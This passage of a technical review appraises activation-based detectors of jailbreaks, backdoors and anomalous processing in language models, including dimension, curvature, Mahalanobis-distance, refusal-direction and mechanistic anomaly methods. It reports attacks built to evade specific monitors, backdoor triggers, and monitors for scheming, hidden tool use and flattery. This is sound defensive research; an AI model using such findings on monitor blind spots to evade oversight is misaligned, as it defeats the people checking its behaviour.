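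The tokens of a coherent passage share a topic and a context, so their activations tend to vary together, in a limited number of directions. Shuffling the tokens gives each one an unrelated context, so the activations vary more independently and spread over more directions.

Coherence makes the tokens within one prompt more alike, but it has the opposite effect on a cloud of last tokens, where each point comes from a different prompt. When the text is intact, the last token's activation can reflect the passage's topic, its grammar and what is likely to come next. Passages differ in all these respects, so the prompts are easier to tell apart and the cloud extends in many directions. A model can extract much less from shuffled text, so the points differ mainly in simpler ways, such as which words are present.

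This explanation goes a little further than the one Viswanathan and colleagues give. They attribute both the lower dimension of shuffled last tokens and the higher dimension of shuffled token clouds to a lack of shared meaning. The two cases differ in whether the points in the cloud represent tokens within one passage or whole passages.

An injected instruction on a new topic might therefore raise the dimension of a token cloud, but an email that the user pasted in for a good reason might also raise it. A detector that relies on dimension might confuse the two.

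### Dimension and surprisal

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 has a surprisal of 4.6. The average surprisal of a prompt's tokens measures how unpredictable the text is to the model.

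Viswanathan and colleagues compared this average with dimension for 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large collection of books, code, papers and web pages. Less predictable texts had higher-dimensional token clouds in all four models they tested. In OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7.

Their explanation starts at the last layer. There, a matrix multiplication turns each activation into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens, and the dimension of the logits tracks that of the activations almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, whose entropy is

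H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is the expected surprisal under the model's own probabilities, so the average entropy and average surprisal are nearly equal over a long text. It remains to show that logits with a higher dimension give a higher entropy.

For that step, the authors offer a simplified case. Suppose there are D possible next tokens and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

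(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D) − 1

or roughly ln D − 0.42 for large D. It is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20.

Real logits need not behave this way, because entropy also depends on their scale. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves all distance ratios unchanged, so GRIDE estimates the same dimension. But the softmax then puts almost all the probability on one token, and the entropy falls towards zero. In Llama, the correlation between average entropy and the logarithm of the logits' dimension was 0.6, so each accounts for 36% of the variance in the other.

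The link to surprisal also appears in early layers, before the model computes any probabilities. Viswanathan and colleagues explain this by noting that a prompt whose token cloud has a high dimension in one layer tends to have a high dimension in the last layer too.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the dimension profile

The detection experiment used three public datasets. Malicious contains malicious and benign prompts, and Jailbreak contains jailbreak attempts and benign prompts. Attack contains only jailbreaks, so Viswanathan and colleagues added benign texts from the Pile. They kept prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens and drew samples of 3,000 jailbreak and 3,000 benign prompts. They trained a logistic regression on the dimensions of 80% of the prompts, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the accuracy over five such splits.

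They compared it with two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, language models that Meta and Google trained to recognise unsafe content. They also tried a second logistic regression that used entropy instead of dimension. The entropy comes from the tuned lens, a linear map trained to convert a middle layer's activation into a next-token prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The average entropy of these predictions gives one number per layer, as dimension does.

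| Method | Accuracy on Malicious | Accuracy on Jailbreak | Accuracy on Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Tuned-lens entropy | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The performance gap between the dimension classifier and the guard models is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier was trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset, with the same labelling rules, and the guard models were not. Guard models are also designed to detect unsafe content, whereas a dataset may label a prompt malicious because it is an attempt to manipulate the model, even if the underlying request is mild. A better baseline would be a classifier trained on the same examples using only their text.

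On the Attack dataset, the classifier reached about 85% accuracy using only the layers up to the middle of the network, so an operator could stop a suspicious prompt before the forward pass finishes.

Accuracy was lower on most shorter prompts. The next table gives accuracies by prompt length in tokens.

| Dataset and measure | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
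| Malicious, dimension | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Malicious, entropy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreak, dimension | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | – |
| Jailbreak, entropy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 | – |
| Attack, dimension | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Attack, entropy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The two tables are hard to reconcile on the Jailbreak dataset. Dimension scores far higher than entropy for prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens (0.92 against 0.65), but far lower at every shorter length. Longer prompts might favour dimension, but that wouldn't explain why entropy's score falls from 0.98 to 0.65 just above 500 tokens.

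One possible explanation is that the dimension and entropy scores for the longer Jailbreak prompts were swapped. Swapping them back would bring both into line with the results for shorter prompts. The same swap would smooth out the 500–600 column, where dimension's score jumps and entropy's drops on both remaining datasets. If the scores were swapped, dimension classified only about 65% of the longer Jailbreak prompts correctly. Viswanathan and colleagues describe both methods as 90% to 95% accurate, but that doesn't settle the question.

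### Does dimension add anything to predictability?

If dimension only measured a text's predictability indirectly, an operator could use entropy or surprisal instead and skip the neighbour search. The results above tend to support this, since entropy beats dimension on two of the three datasets in the main comparison and in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and length.

But the two measures are not interchangeable. In Llama, which the detector uses, dimension and tuned-lens entropy have a correlation of about −0.5 around layer 20. The surprisal argument would suggest a positive correlation, and Viswanathan and colleagues leave the discrepancy for future work. The two measures also share only about a quarter of their variance, so dimension could contain information about a prompt that entropy does not.

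Whether that information helps to detect attacks is an open question. The paper describes dimension and entropy as complementary but reports accuracies only for each separately. Training a third classifier on both would show whether adding dimension to entropy improves on entropy alone. The prompt's average surprisal, a single number computed from the model's ordinary output, would be a still simpler baseline.

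Later work on entropy suggests that predictability itself may be a poor guide to harm. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a middle layer's activation without the trained map that the tuned lens uses. The harmful prompts came from three collections, and the harmless ones came from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak.

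They were mainly interested in how entropy changes from the start of a prompt to its end. Their best score, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma. About 69% of the way through the network, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma.

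Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend is informative and that plain averages are much less so. This holds for Llama at the layer they focus on, where mean entropy has an AUROC of only 0.66. At the last layer they measured, however, mean entropy reaches an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen, close to the best trend score. In Llama, even the highest entropy in a prompt at the first layer has an AUROC of 0.93. This score may largely reflect vocabulary and length, because the model has done almost no processing by then and the highest value tends to rise with the number of tokens.

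The most revealing test changed only the harmless prompts, replacing them with JailbreakBench's benign requests on sensitive themes, such as a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. The average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 for both Llama and Qwen, so the score usually ranked harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones. With StrongREJECT as the harmful set, the AUROC in Llama was 0.09. Nikolenko and colleagues infer that the score responds to how a prompt is written, not to whether it is harmful. They did not compare the score with length, topic, perplexity or a probe on the activations.

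Viswanathan and colleagues did not run this test on dimension. Since dimension is tied to surprisal, it may well have the same weakness.

### CurvaLID

Another detector combines dimension with curvature but never reads the protected model. Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, pass each prompt through a small separate network and measure its geometry there. The paper later took the title *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension*. The method has five steps:

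1. Convert the words of each prompt into vectors with RoBERTa, an encoder, and pad all prompts to the same length.
2. Train a small convolutional network to recognise which of four benign collections a prompt comes from. The collections are Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, which consist mostly of questions and instructions.
3. For each prompt to be classified, take the vector from the network's second-to-last layer and estimate its LID from the nearest vectors of other prompts. This score is PromptLID.
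4. In each of the two convolutional layers, average a measure of curvature between successive words, called TextCurv.
5. Give PromptLID and the two averages to a second small network trained to separate benign prompts from adversarial ones.

An operator can therefore use CurvaLID with any language model, including one whose activations they cannot access. However, the scores contain no information about how the protected model processes the prompt, so a jailbreak that works on one model and fails on another gets the same score for both. CurvaLID's results are evidence about the text of adversarial prompts and cannot show that attacks change a language model's activations.

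PromptLID uses the method of moments. If the neighbours fill d dimensions evenly, their average distance μ is d/(d + 1) times the distance w to the farthest one. Solving for d gives

LID = μ / (w − μ)

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7, which agrees with the maximum-likelihood estimate. The definition in the paper's first version has an extra factor of k, the number of neighbours, which would turn 1.7 into 6.7. This is probably a misprint, because the pseudocode in the appendix leaves the factor out. Multiplying every score by the same constant need not change the detector's decisions, but the result would no longer be a dimension.

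Yung and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 benign and 1,319 adversarial prompts. It labelled 99.2% of them correctly, catching every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the benign ones. At that false positive rate, if 1 input in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 160 false alarms for each attack it caught.

They also replaced the final classifier with outlier detectors that need no adversarial examples, and accuracy fell to about 91%. Local outlier factor flagged 4.7% of benign prompts and missed 16% of attacks, while isolation forest flagged 9% and missed about 10%. This test is more realistic for new kinds of attack, and its false positive rates are far too high for ordinary traffic.

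Most of the accuracy comes from PromptLID, which was 95.8% accurate on its own, while TextCurv from either layer reached 78%. The average PromptLID was 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones.

As in image classifiers, clustering could explain the high values. The convolutional network learns to separate the four benign collections, so a prompt that belongs to none of them can land between clusters. PromptLID may therefore measure how little a prompt resembles the four collections.

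One result from Yung and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this explanation. When they used only Orca and MMLU as benign training data, the detector still accepted 96% of AlpacaEval prompts and 92% of TruthfulQA prompts, so unfamiliar benign prompts do not all look adversarial to it. But like the training prompts, these are short questions and instructions, and a long document or a role-playing game would be a harder test.

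### Length and source

Yung and colleagues also measured the overall dimension of each prompt's word vectors, which is close to what Viswanathan and colleagues measure in Llama. It did not separate benign prompts from adversarial ones. It correlated strongly with prompt length (0.92), and removing punctuation and common words such as "the" barely changed this correlation.

Viswanathan and colleagues limited the effect of length by keeping only prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. Their results for narrow length ranges are a better control. On the Attack dataset, intrinsic dimension is 88% to 89% accurate in each range from 100 to 500 tokens. Prompts in the same range differ in length by at most 100 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain this accuracy.

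However, the difference in dimension could come from the source of the text. The attacks in this dataset are instructions to a chatbot, and the benign examples are extracts from the Pile, a mixture of scientific papers, code and web pages. Dimension varies with how predictable a text is, so it should differ between these two sources even if none of the instructions were malicious.

Length is harder to rule out for CurvaLID. The median benign prompt has 106 characters, or about 20 words. Yung and colleagues removed the benign prompts shorter than that, still got 99.0% accuracy, and concluded that length has little effect. But jailbreaks that assign the model a role often run to hundreds of words, so the remaining benign prompts could still be much shorter than many of the attacks. A convincing control would use benign and adversarial prompts of matching lengths.

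Padding alone could produce a difference in curvature. A short prompt ends in a long run of identical padding vectors, and the angle between identical vectors is zero. If the average includes these positions, short prompts will have a low TextCurv regardless of their content.

The adversarial prompts also contain plainer clues:

- To make the 349 prompts for one attack, GCG, Yung and colleagues generated a single string of characters that works on many requests. If they added it to all of them, as the method normally does, the training and test prompts end in the same string.
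- The 300 MathAttack prompts are arithmetic word problems, altered to make a model answer wrongly. Once common words are gone, the words that most often appear as nearest neighbours in this set include "apples", "money", "sold" and "bought".
- In a separate test on nine other languages, CurvaLID was 99.4% accurate. The attacks were in languages such as Korean, Arabic and Swahili, while the benign prompts came from the same four English collections, so recognising English would have been enough.

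The paper reports no classifier based on word counts or length alone. Such baselines can do well, as Kale and Vishwanath showed when they compared seven simple counts with injection probes. Here, a classifier based on a list of the most common words in each prompt might come close to 99%.

In one test that preserved the topic, Yung and colleagues had GPT-4o reorder the words in each sentence of the adversarial prompts while keeping the meaning, and accuracy was still 98.4%. This suggests that the detector does not depend on exact word order, but it could still depend on vocabulary, length or source, which reordering leaves mostly intact.

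### How ordinary text changes curvature

TextCurv is unlike curvature in the usual sense. For the vectors u and v of two successive words, with an angle θ between them, it is

TextCurv = θ / (1/|u| + 1/|v|)

Yung and colleagues derive their curvature measure from the definition of curvature as the change in a curve's direction divided by the distance travelled. But the angle θ in their formula is between two positions as seen from the origin, not between two directions of travel. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, which has zero curvature, yet the angles between successive points are 45 and about 18 degrees. The denominator is not a distance either. They chose it to give more weight to turns between important words, since longer word vectors tend to carry more meaning.

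Adversarial prompts had a TextCurv 33% to 46% higher than benign ones, depending on the layer of the convolutional network and the source of the word vectors. In the word vectors, before the network processed them, the average was 5.42 for adversarial prompts and 4.91 for benign ones, a difference of 10%. Most of the gap therefore arises in the network, which was trained to tell benign collections apart.

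Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured curvature inside a language model, Gemma 2 27B, and without any attacks. They treat the activations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on of successive tokens at one layer as a path. The step from one token to the next is

v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k

and the curvature is the average angle between successive steps. It is zero if the path is straight.

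Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, follows a different path, that of a single token from layer to layer. If v is the velocity along this path and a the acceleration, both estimated from neighbouring layers, the curvature is

κ = √(|v|²|a|² − (v · a)²) / |v|³

with lengths and angles weighted by their effect on the model's output scores. The three measures do not even agree on what happens when every vector doubles in length:

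| Measure | Path | Effect of doubling every vector |
|---|---|---|
| Yung and colleagues | From word to word, in a separate network | Doubles |
| Hosseini and colleagues | From token to token, at one layer of the language model | No change |
| Manson | From layer to layer, for one token | Halves |

A finding that "adversarial prompts have higher curvature" under one definition therefore implies nothing about the others.

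Hosseini and colleagues found that ordinary passages follow straighter paths in the middle layers than in the first, and that shuffling the tokens weakens this effect. They then gave the model random walks on a grid of 36 words, where only neighbouring words could follow each other. As the walk got longer, the model became better at predicting valid moves. The path through a short test sequence also became straighter, and its effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell.

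The test sequences all had the same length, so the fall in dimension came from the longer text before them rather than from the number of points. Controlling for the number of tokens measured is therefore not enough, because the preceding context can also change their geometry.

The format of a harmless prompt can raise or lower curvature. In one task, the model saw a series of questions and answers that matched countries with their capitals. After the first example, the path through the question became much less straight, by 2.18 standard deviations. If both sets of values were normally distributed, a single threshold could be used to distinguish the first question from the second about 86% of the time. The path through the fixed characters between question and answer became straighter with each example, and the path through the answer showed no clear change. In a set of multiple-choice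 riddles, eight earlier examples made the path through the options straighter and the path through the answer less straight.

Jailbreaks often use the same formats, such as fixed templates and long series of example exchanges. A change in curvature might therefore come from the template, whether or not the request inside it is harmful.

Small changes of wording also affect curvature. Manson wrote 20 sets of closely matched prompts, none of them an attack, for two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. In one set, the neutral prompt advises a speaker to practise "repeatedly", and the variants replace this word with others such as "nervously" or "desperately". Curvature changed from the replaced word onwards. In Llama it changed more for stronger words, while in Gemma moderate and strong words had more similar effects.

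To attribute a difference in curvature to an attack, an experiment would need harmless prompts with the same template, tone and number of examples as the attack prompts. Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Manson tested attacks, and CurvaLID's harmless prompts do not match its attacks in these respects.

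## Distance from normal activations

Measuring how far an activation lies from those that ordinary inputs produce is more direct than estimating dimension or curvature. Detectors of this kind fit a model to normal activations, usually without any examples of attacks, and flag whatever lies too far away. They can therefore catch new attacks, but they also tend to flag harmless inputs that the normal data did not cover.

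### Mahalanobis distance

Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the same displacement can be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another. Mahalanobis distance allows for this. Let μ be the mean of the normal activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The squared distance of an activation h is

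D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 0.25, and μ = (0, 0). The formula becomes

D² = h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.25

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the centre, but (2, 0) is one standard deviation away and scores 1, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away and scores 16.

The score also depends on correlations between entries. If both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) fits the usual pattern and scores about 1.05, while (1, −1) does not and scores 20. A version that ignores correlations gives both points a score of 2.

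Many detectors ignore correlations because a full covariance matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. With activations of length 4,096 and only 1,000 normal prompts, the estimated Σ has no inverse. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this simpler distance to the change in the last token's activation from each layer to the next. It reports that the most useful signals lie in entries that vary little on clean inputs. Backdoors show up at different depths in different models (middle layers in Llama 3, late ones in Gemma 2), so the method scores every layer.

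### Densities and neighbours

A single mean and covariance describe a single cluster. If normal activations form two tight clusters at −5 and +5 on a line, their mean is 0, and a point at 0 has the lowest possible distance even though no normal input produces an activation there.

Density methods avoid this by estimating how many normal activations lie near a point. Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance to the closest few normal activations, as Hasanebrahimi and colleagues did for CLIP. Local outlier factor, which Yung and colleagues tried in place of their classifier, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so a point at the edge of a loose cluster doesn't look suspicious just because its neighbours are far away.

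These methods came to language models from image classifiers. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) credit Lee and colleagues with the standard design, which computes a Mahalanobis distance at each layer and combines the distances with a logistic regression. Ma and colleagues combined LID values across layers in the same way.

### When the distance is a linear probe

Suppose we also have adversarial examples. Let μ₀ be the centre of the clean activations and μ₁ the centre of the adversarial ones, and suppose both groups have the same covariance Σ. A natural score is the squared distance to the clean centre minus the squared distance to the adversarial centre. Both distances contain the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels, leaving

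D₀² − D₁² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀ − μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁

This score has the form w · h + b, with w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), so the detector is a linear probe. For example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, a clean centre at (0, 0) and an adversarial centre at (2, 2), the score is h₁ + 16h₂ − 17. Statisticians call this rule linear discriminant analysis. It computes the weights from means and covariances, while logistic regression fits them to the labels directly, but both divide the space with a flat boundary.

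If the two covariances differ, the terms no longer cancel and the boundary curves. A curved boundary helps when an attack changes the spread of the activations but not their centre. For example, if clean and adversarial activations both centre on 0 along some direction, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, no linear score along that direction separates them well, but distance from 0 does.

A detector that models only normal data also has a curved boundary. It flags everything outside an ellipsoid, whichever direction the input moved in, but covering every direction makes it less sensitive to a shift in any single one. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which is about 90 for d = 4,096. An attack that moves activations by three standard deviations in one direction raises D² by only 9 on average, a tenth of its standard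 deviation, so even the best threshold on D² would barely beat chance. A linear probe that had learned the direction would be right about 93% of the time, given equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs.

Reducing the number of dimensions first makes the same shift easier to detect. In 15 dimensions, D² has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a rise of 9 is 1.6 standard deviations.

### Refusal profiles across layers

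Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), builds on the finding that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. At a given layer, they estimate this refusal direction from the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts. They compute the cosine of the angle between this direction and the activation of each of the prompt's last five tokens. Doing this at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B gives the 15 dimensions that RTV uses.

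RTV estimates a mean and covariance for each of two groups, 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. A new prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these 200 prompts' scores, for a target false positive rate of 5%.

RTV counts plain harmful requests as normal, since the model should refuse them by itself, and looks for prompts that resemble neither these nor harmless requests. The jailbreaks that Derya and Sunar built to evade JBShield, an earlier detector, have cosines near zero at layer 18, which puts them between the two groups. By layer 32 they have moved towards the harmful group. A linear probe trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts would give these jailbreaks intermediate scores at layer 18, so no single threshold on that score would flag them while passing both plain harmful and harmless requests.

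RTV caught all 164 of these jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate and 81% of them at 1%, with an AUROC of 0.995. On standard attacks, with 50 prompts each, the results were more mixed:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| SAA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DrAttack | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Puzzler | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zulu | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Base64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| IJP | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 0.72 |
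| PAIR | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The comparison gives an advantage to JBShield, which needs 30 examples of each type of attack and relies on the operator knowing which type to expect. RTV does worst on PAIR, whose fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless requests. When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, their best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

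RTV's perfect scores on requests translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64 (as strings of letters and digits) may overstate how well it detects jailbreaks. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so RTV might flag a harmless question in Zulu just as readily. The test used only 200 non-jailbreak prompts, so the 1% false positive rate represents about two prompts. All the results come from one model.

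### Separating the goal from the framing

Fluent jailbreaks like PAIR's often keep a harmful request intact and change only how they present it, for example as a scene in a film script. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) call this presentation the framing. They try to separate it from the goal and look for anomalies in the framing alone.

They used GPT-4.1 to write prompts with the same goal in different framings and prompts with the same framing but different goals. Together with plain requests, these made 6,269 prompts and about 176,000 matched pairs. They then trained a small network that reads a language model's activation and outputs two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulls goal vectors together when two prompts share a goal, and framing vectors together when they share a framing. It also penalises overlap between the two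 vectors and requires that the original activation can be reconstructed from them.

The detector, FrameShield, computes the mean and covariance of the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts. It discards the highest-variance directions, which together account for 80% of the total variance, and adds up the squared deviations along the remaining directions, each divided by that direction's variance. This is Mahalanobis distance without the high-variance directions. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.25, it would drop the first direction, so (2, 0) would score 0 and (0, 2) would still score 16.

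FrameShield averaged 73% accuracy on the matched prompts across eight models when it used the last layer, compared with 67% for JBShield. Its average rose to 81% when Farzam and colleagues chose the layer that best separated benign from harmful calibration prompts. That version beat JBShield on all eight models, though by only one percentage point on Llama 3 8B. Choosing the layer requires harmful examples, so the detector is no longer built only from normal data.

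The separation of goal from framing is also incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt's framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vector, and its goal explained 18%. Some of FrameShield's success may therefore come from detecting harmful goals, and it may generalise less well to new goals than it would if the separation were complete.

Farzam and colleagues set the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate, assuming that benign framing vectors are roughly Gaussian, but the actual rate may be far from 5%. On Llama 2 7B, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 score of 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks). If half the test prompts were attacks, these figures imply that the detector caught nearly all of them but also flagged about 80% of the benign prompts.

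On a separate set of the original jailbreaks, the ranking depends on the measure. For Mistral 7B, FrameShield had higher accuracy (0.92 against 0.88) but a much lower F1 score (0.64 against 0.88).

### Tensor decomposition

Another way to reduce the number of dimensions is to look for patterns that recur across prompts, tokens and activation entries together. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* stacks the activations of many prompts at one layer into a three-dimensional array, or tensor, whose entry x(i, j, k) is the k-th activation value of token j in prompt i. It then approximates the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

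x(i, j, k) ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ(i) · bᵣ(j) · cᵣ(k)

Here bᵣ describes where in the prompt pattern r appears, cᵣ describes which activation entries it involves, and aᵣ(i) is its strength in prompt i. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers. A small classifier then learns from labelled examples which values indicate a jailbreak.

The experiments covered eight models: base and instruction-trained versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a Llama with its refusal training removed, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The paper reports high F1 scores for all eight, with jailbreaks separable from early layers onwards. It presents these results as evidence that a model encodes adversarial intent soon after reading the prompt.

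Vocabulary and length could explain the early separation just as well. The jailbreaks were mostly role play and explicit orders to ignore safety rules, which have a distinctive style. The data contained no optimised attacks such as GCG or PAIR. Prompts must have the same length to fit in one array, so if shorter prompts were padded, the token patterns could partly reflect prompt length.

For new prompts, the method reduces to a linear probe. It multiplies a layer's feature vector x by a fixed matrix to get z = Wᵀx, then applies a logistic regression to z. The score is therefore

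v · (Wᵀx) + b = (Wv) · x + b

where v contains the regression's weights. This is a linear probe whose direction must be a combination of W's columns. The restriction may help when there are few examples, but it adds no curved boundary.

In the paper's best-known result, skipping the layers with the highest jailbreak scores in the Llama without refusal training stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal answer. A jailbreak counted as stopped if the output was garbled.

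### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, aims to flag unusual processing inside a model. Such processing can produce an ordinary-looking output, and an unusual input doesn't always cause it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model might predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The images could be identical, so only the reasons for the prediction would distinguish the two cases.

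In a LessWrong post, Erik Jenner describes a detector that gets a model and a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal. The detector must then classify new inputs as normal or anomalous without having seen any labelled anomalies. Jenner notes that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted definition, so in practice researchers build test cases in which they think they know the answer.

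The research group EleutherAI built such cases by fine-tuning "quirky" models. These models answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name like Alice and use a fixed but unreliable rule when it contains a name like Bob. The detector is trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names. The test uses hard questions and new names, so even the normal test inputs differ from the detector's training data.

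For Mistral 7B, EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was at least 0.988 on most datasets but much lower on three, which covered science questions, text sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. On the science questions, over 95% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, so even normal inputs looked very different between the two sets.

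A detector that also used all the unlabelled test data together reached an average of 0.94. It gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most relative to the trusted data. Like other batch methods, it would probably gain less if only a few inputs in the batch were anomalous.

Llama 3.1 8B was harder. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report these AUROCs, averaged over their detectors:

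| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on the last two tasks, so the detectors missed a real change in behaviour. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that models can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and the group paused the work.

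EleutherAI found that the best predictor of a detector's success was the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. So the detectors mostly worked where the two groups had clearly different centres, where a linear probe trained with labels should also work.

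More elaborate methods made little difference. Across datasets and layers, the scores for Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. In its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI also tested features closer to a mechanism, such as estimates of how replacing each attention head's output with its average would affect the answer. None of these consistently beat plain activations, although they did better on a few tasks.

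Some of the early success came from the names in the prompts. When every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", a detector could recognise the name without responding to how the model reached its answer. With several names of each kind, Mahalanobis distance performed worse or no better on every dataset but one.

EleutherAI also ran a small test on adversarial images. Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist attacks.

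Mahalanobis distance has a similar limit on backdoored language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. Mahalanobis distance detected these prompts with an AUROC of 0.94. In another version, the trigger was a user biography that implied the person was a software engineer. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55, while TED, a detector based on topological features, reached 0.76. Such a biography is an ordinary input, so its activation may be close to normal even though the model's response is abnormal.

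Keenan and colleagues' own method reached 0.98 on that trigger without using activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on the new input and on trusted ones. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably processing the inputs in similar ways. This requires many forward passes and gradient computations, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from an activation monitor that needs less compute. It can also detect unfamiliar images, so it may flag harmless inputs that are merely unusual.

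### Harmless but unusual inputs

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including jailbreaks, scheming and extreme flattery. They scored each conversation by adding the guard model's score to a multiple of the conversation's Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data.

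For Gemma 2 9B, adding the distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. Recall rose most on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%. The combined detector still caught only 1.8% of conversations where the model wrote insecure code and 8.5% of those where it hid its tool use.

In a plot of activations from a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B, conversations similar to the training data lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance gave the largest relative gains for failures far from this line, of which the guard model had caught few or none. Flattery lay close to the line, which may explain why distance added less there.

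To test harmless but unusual inputs, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. The distance measure correctly identified the language as unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity doesn't show whether a conversation is harmful. A detector based on the text's unpredictability flagged only 10.9%, and its average recall on the real failures was nearly the same as the distance measure's, at 43.1%.

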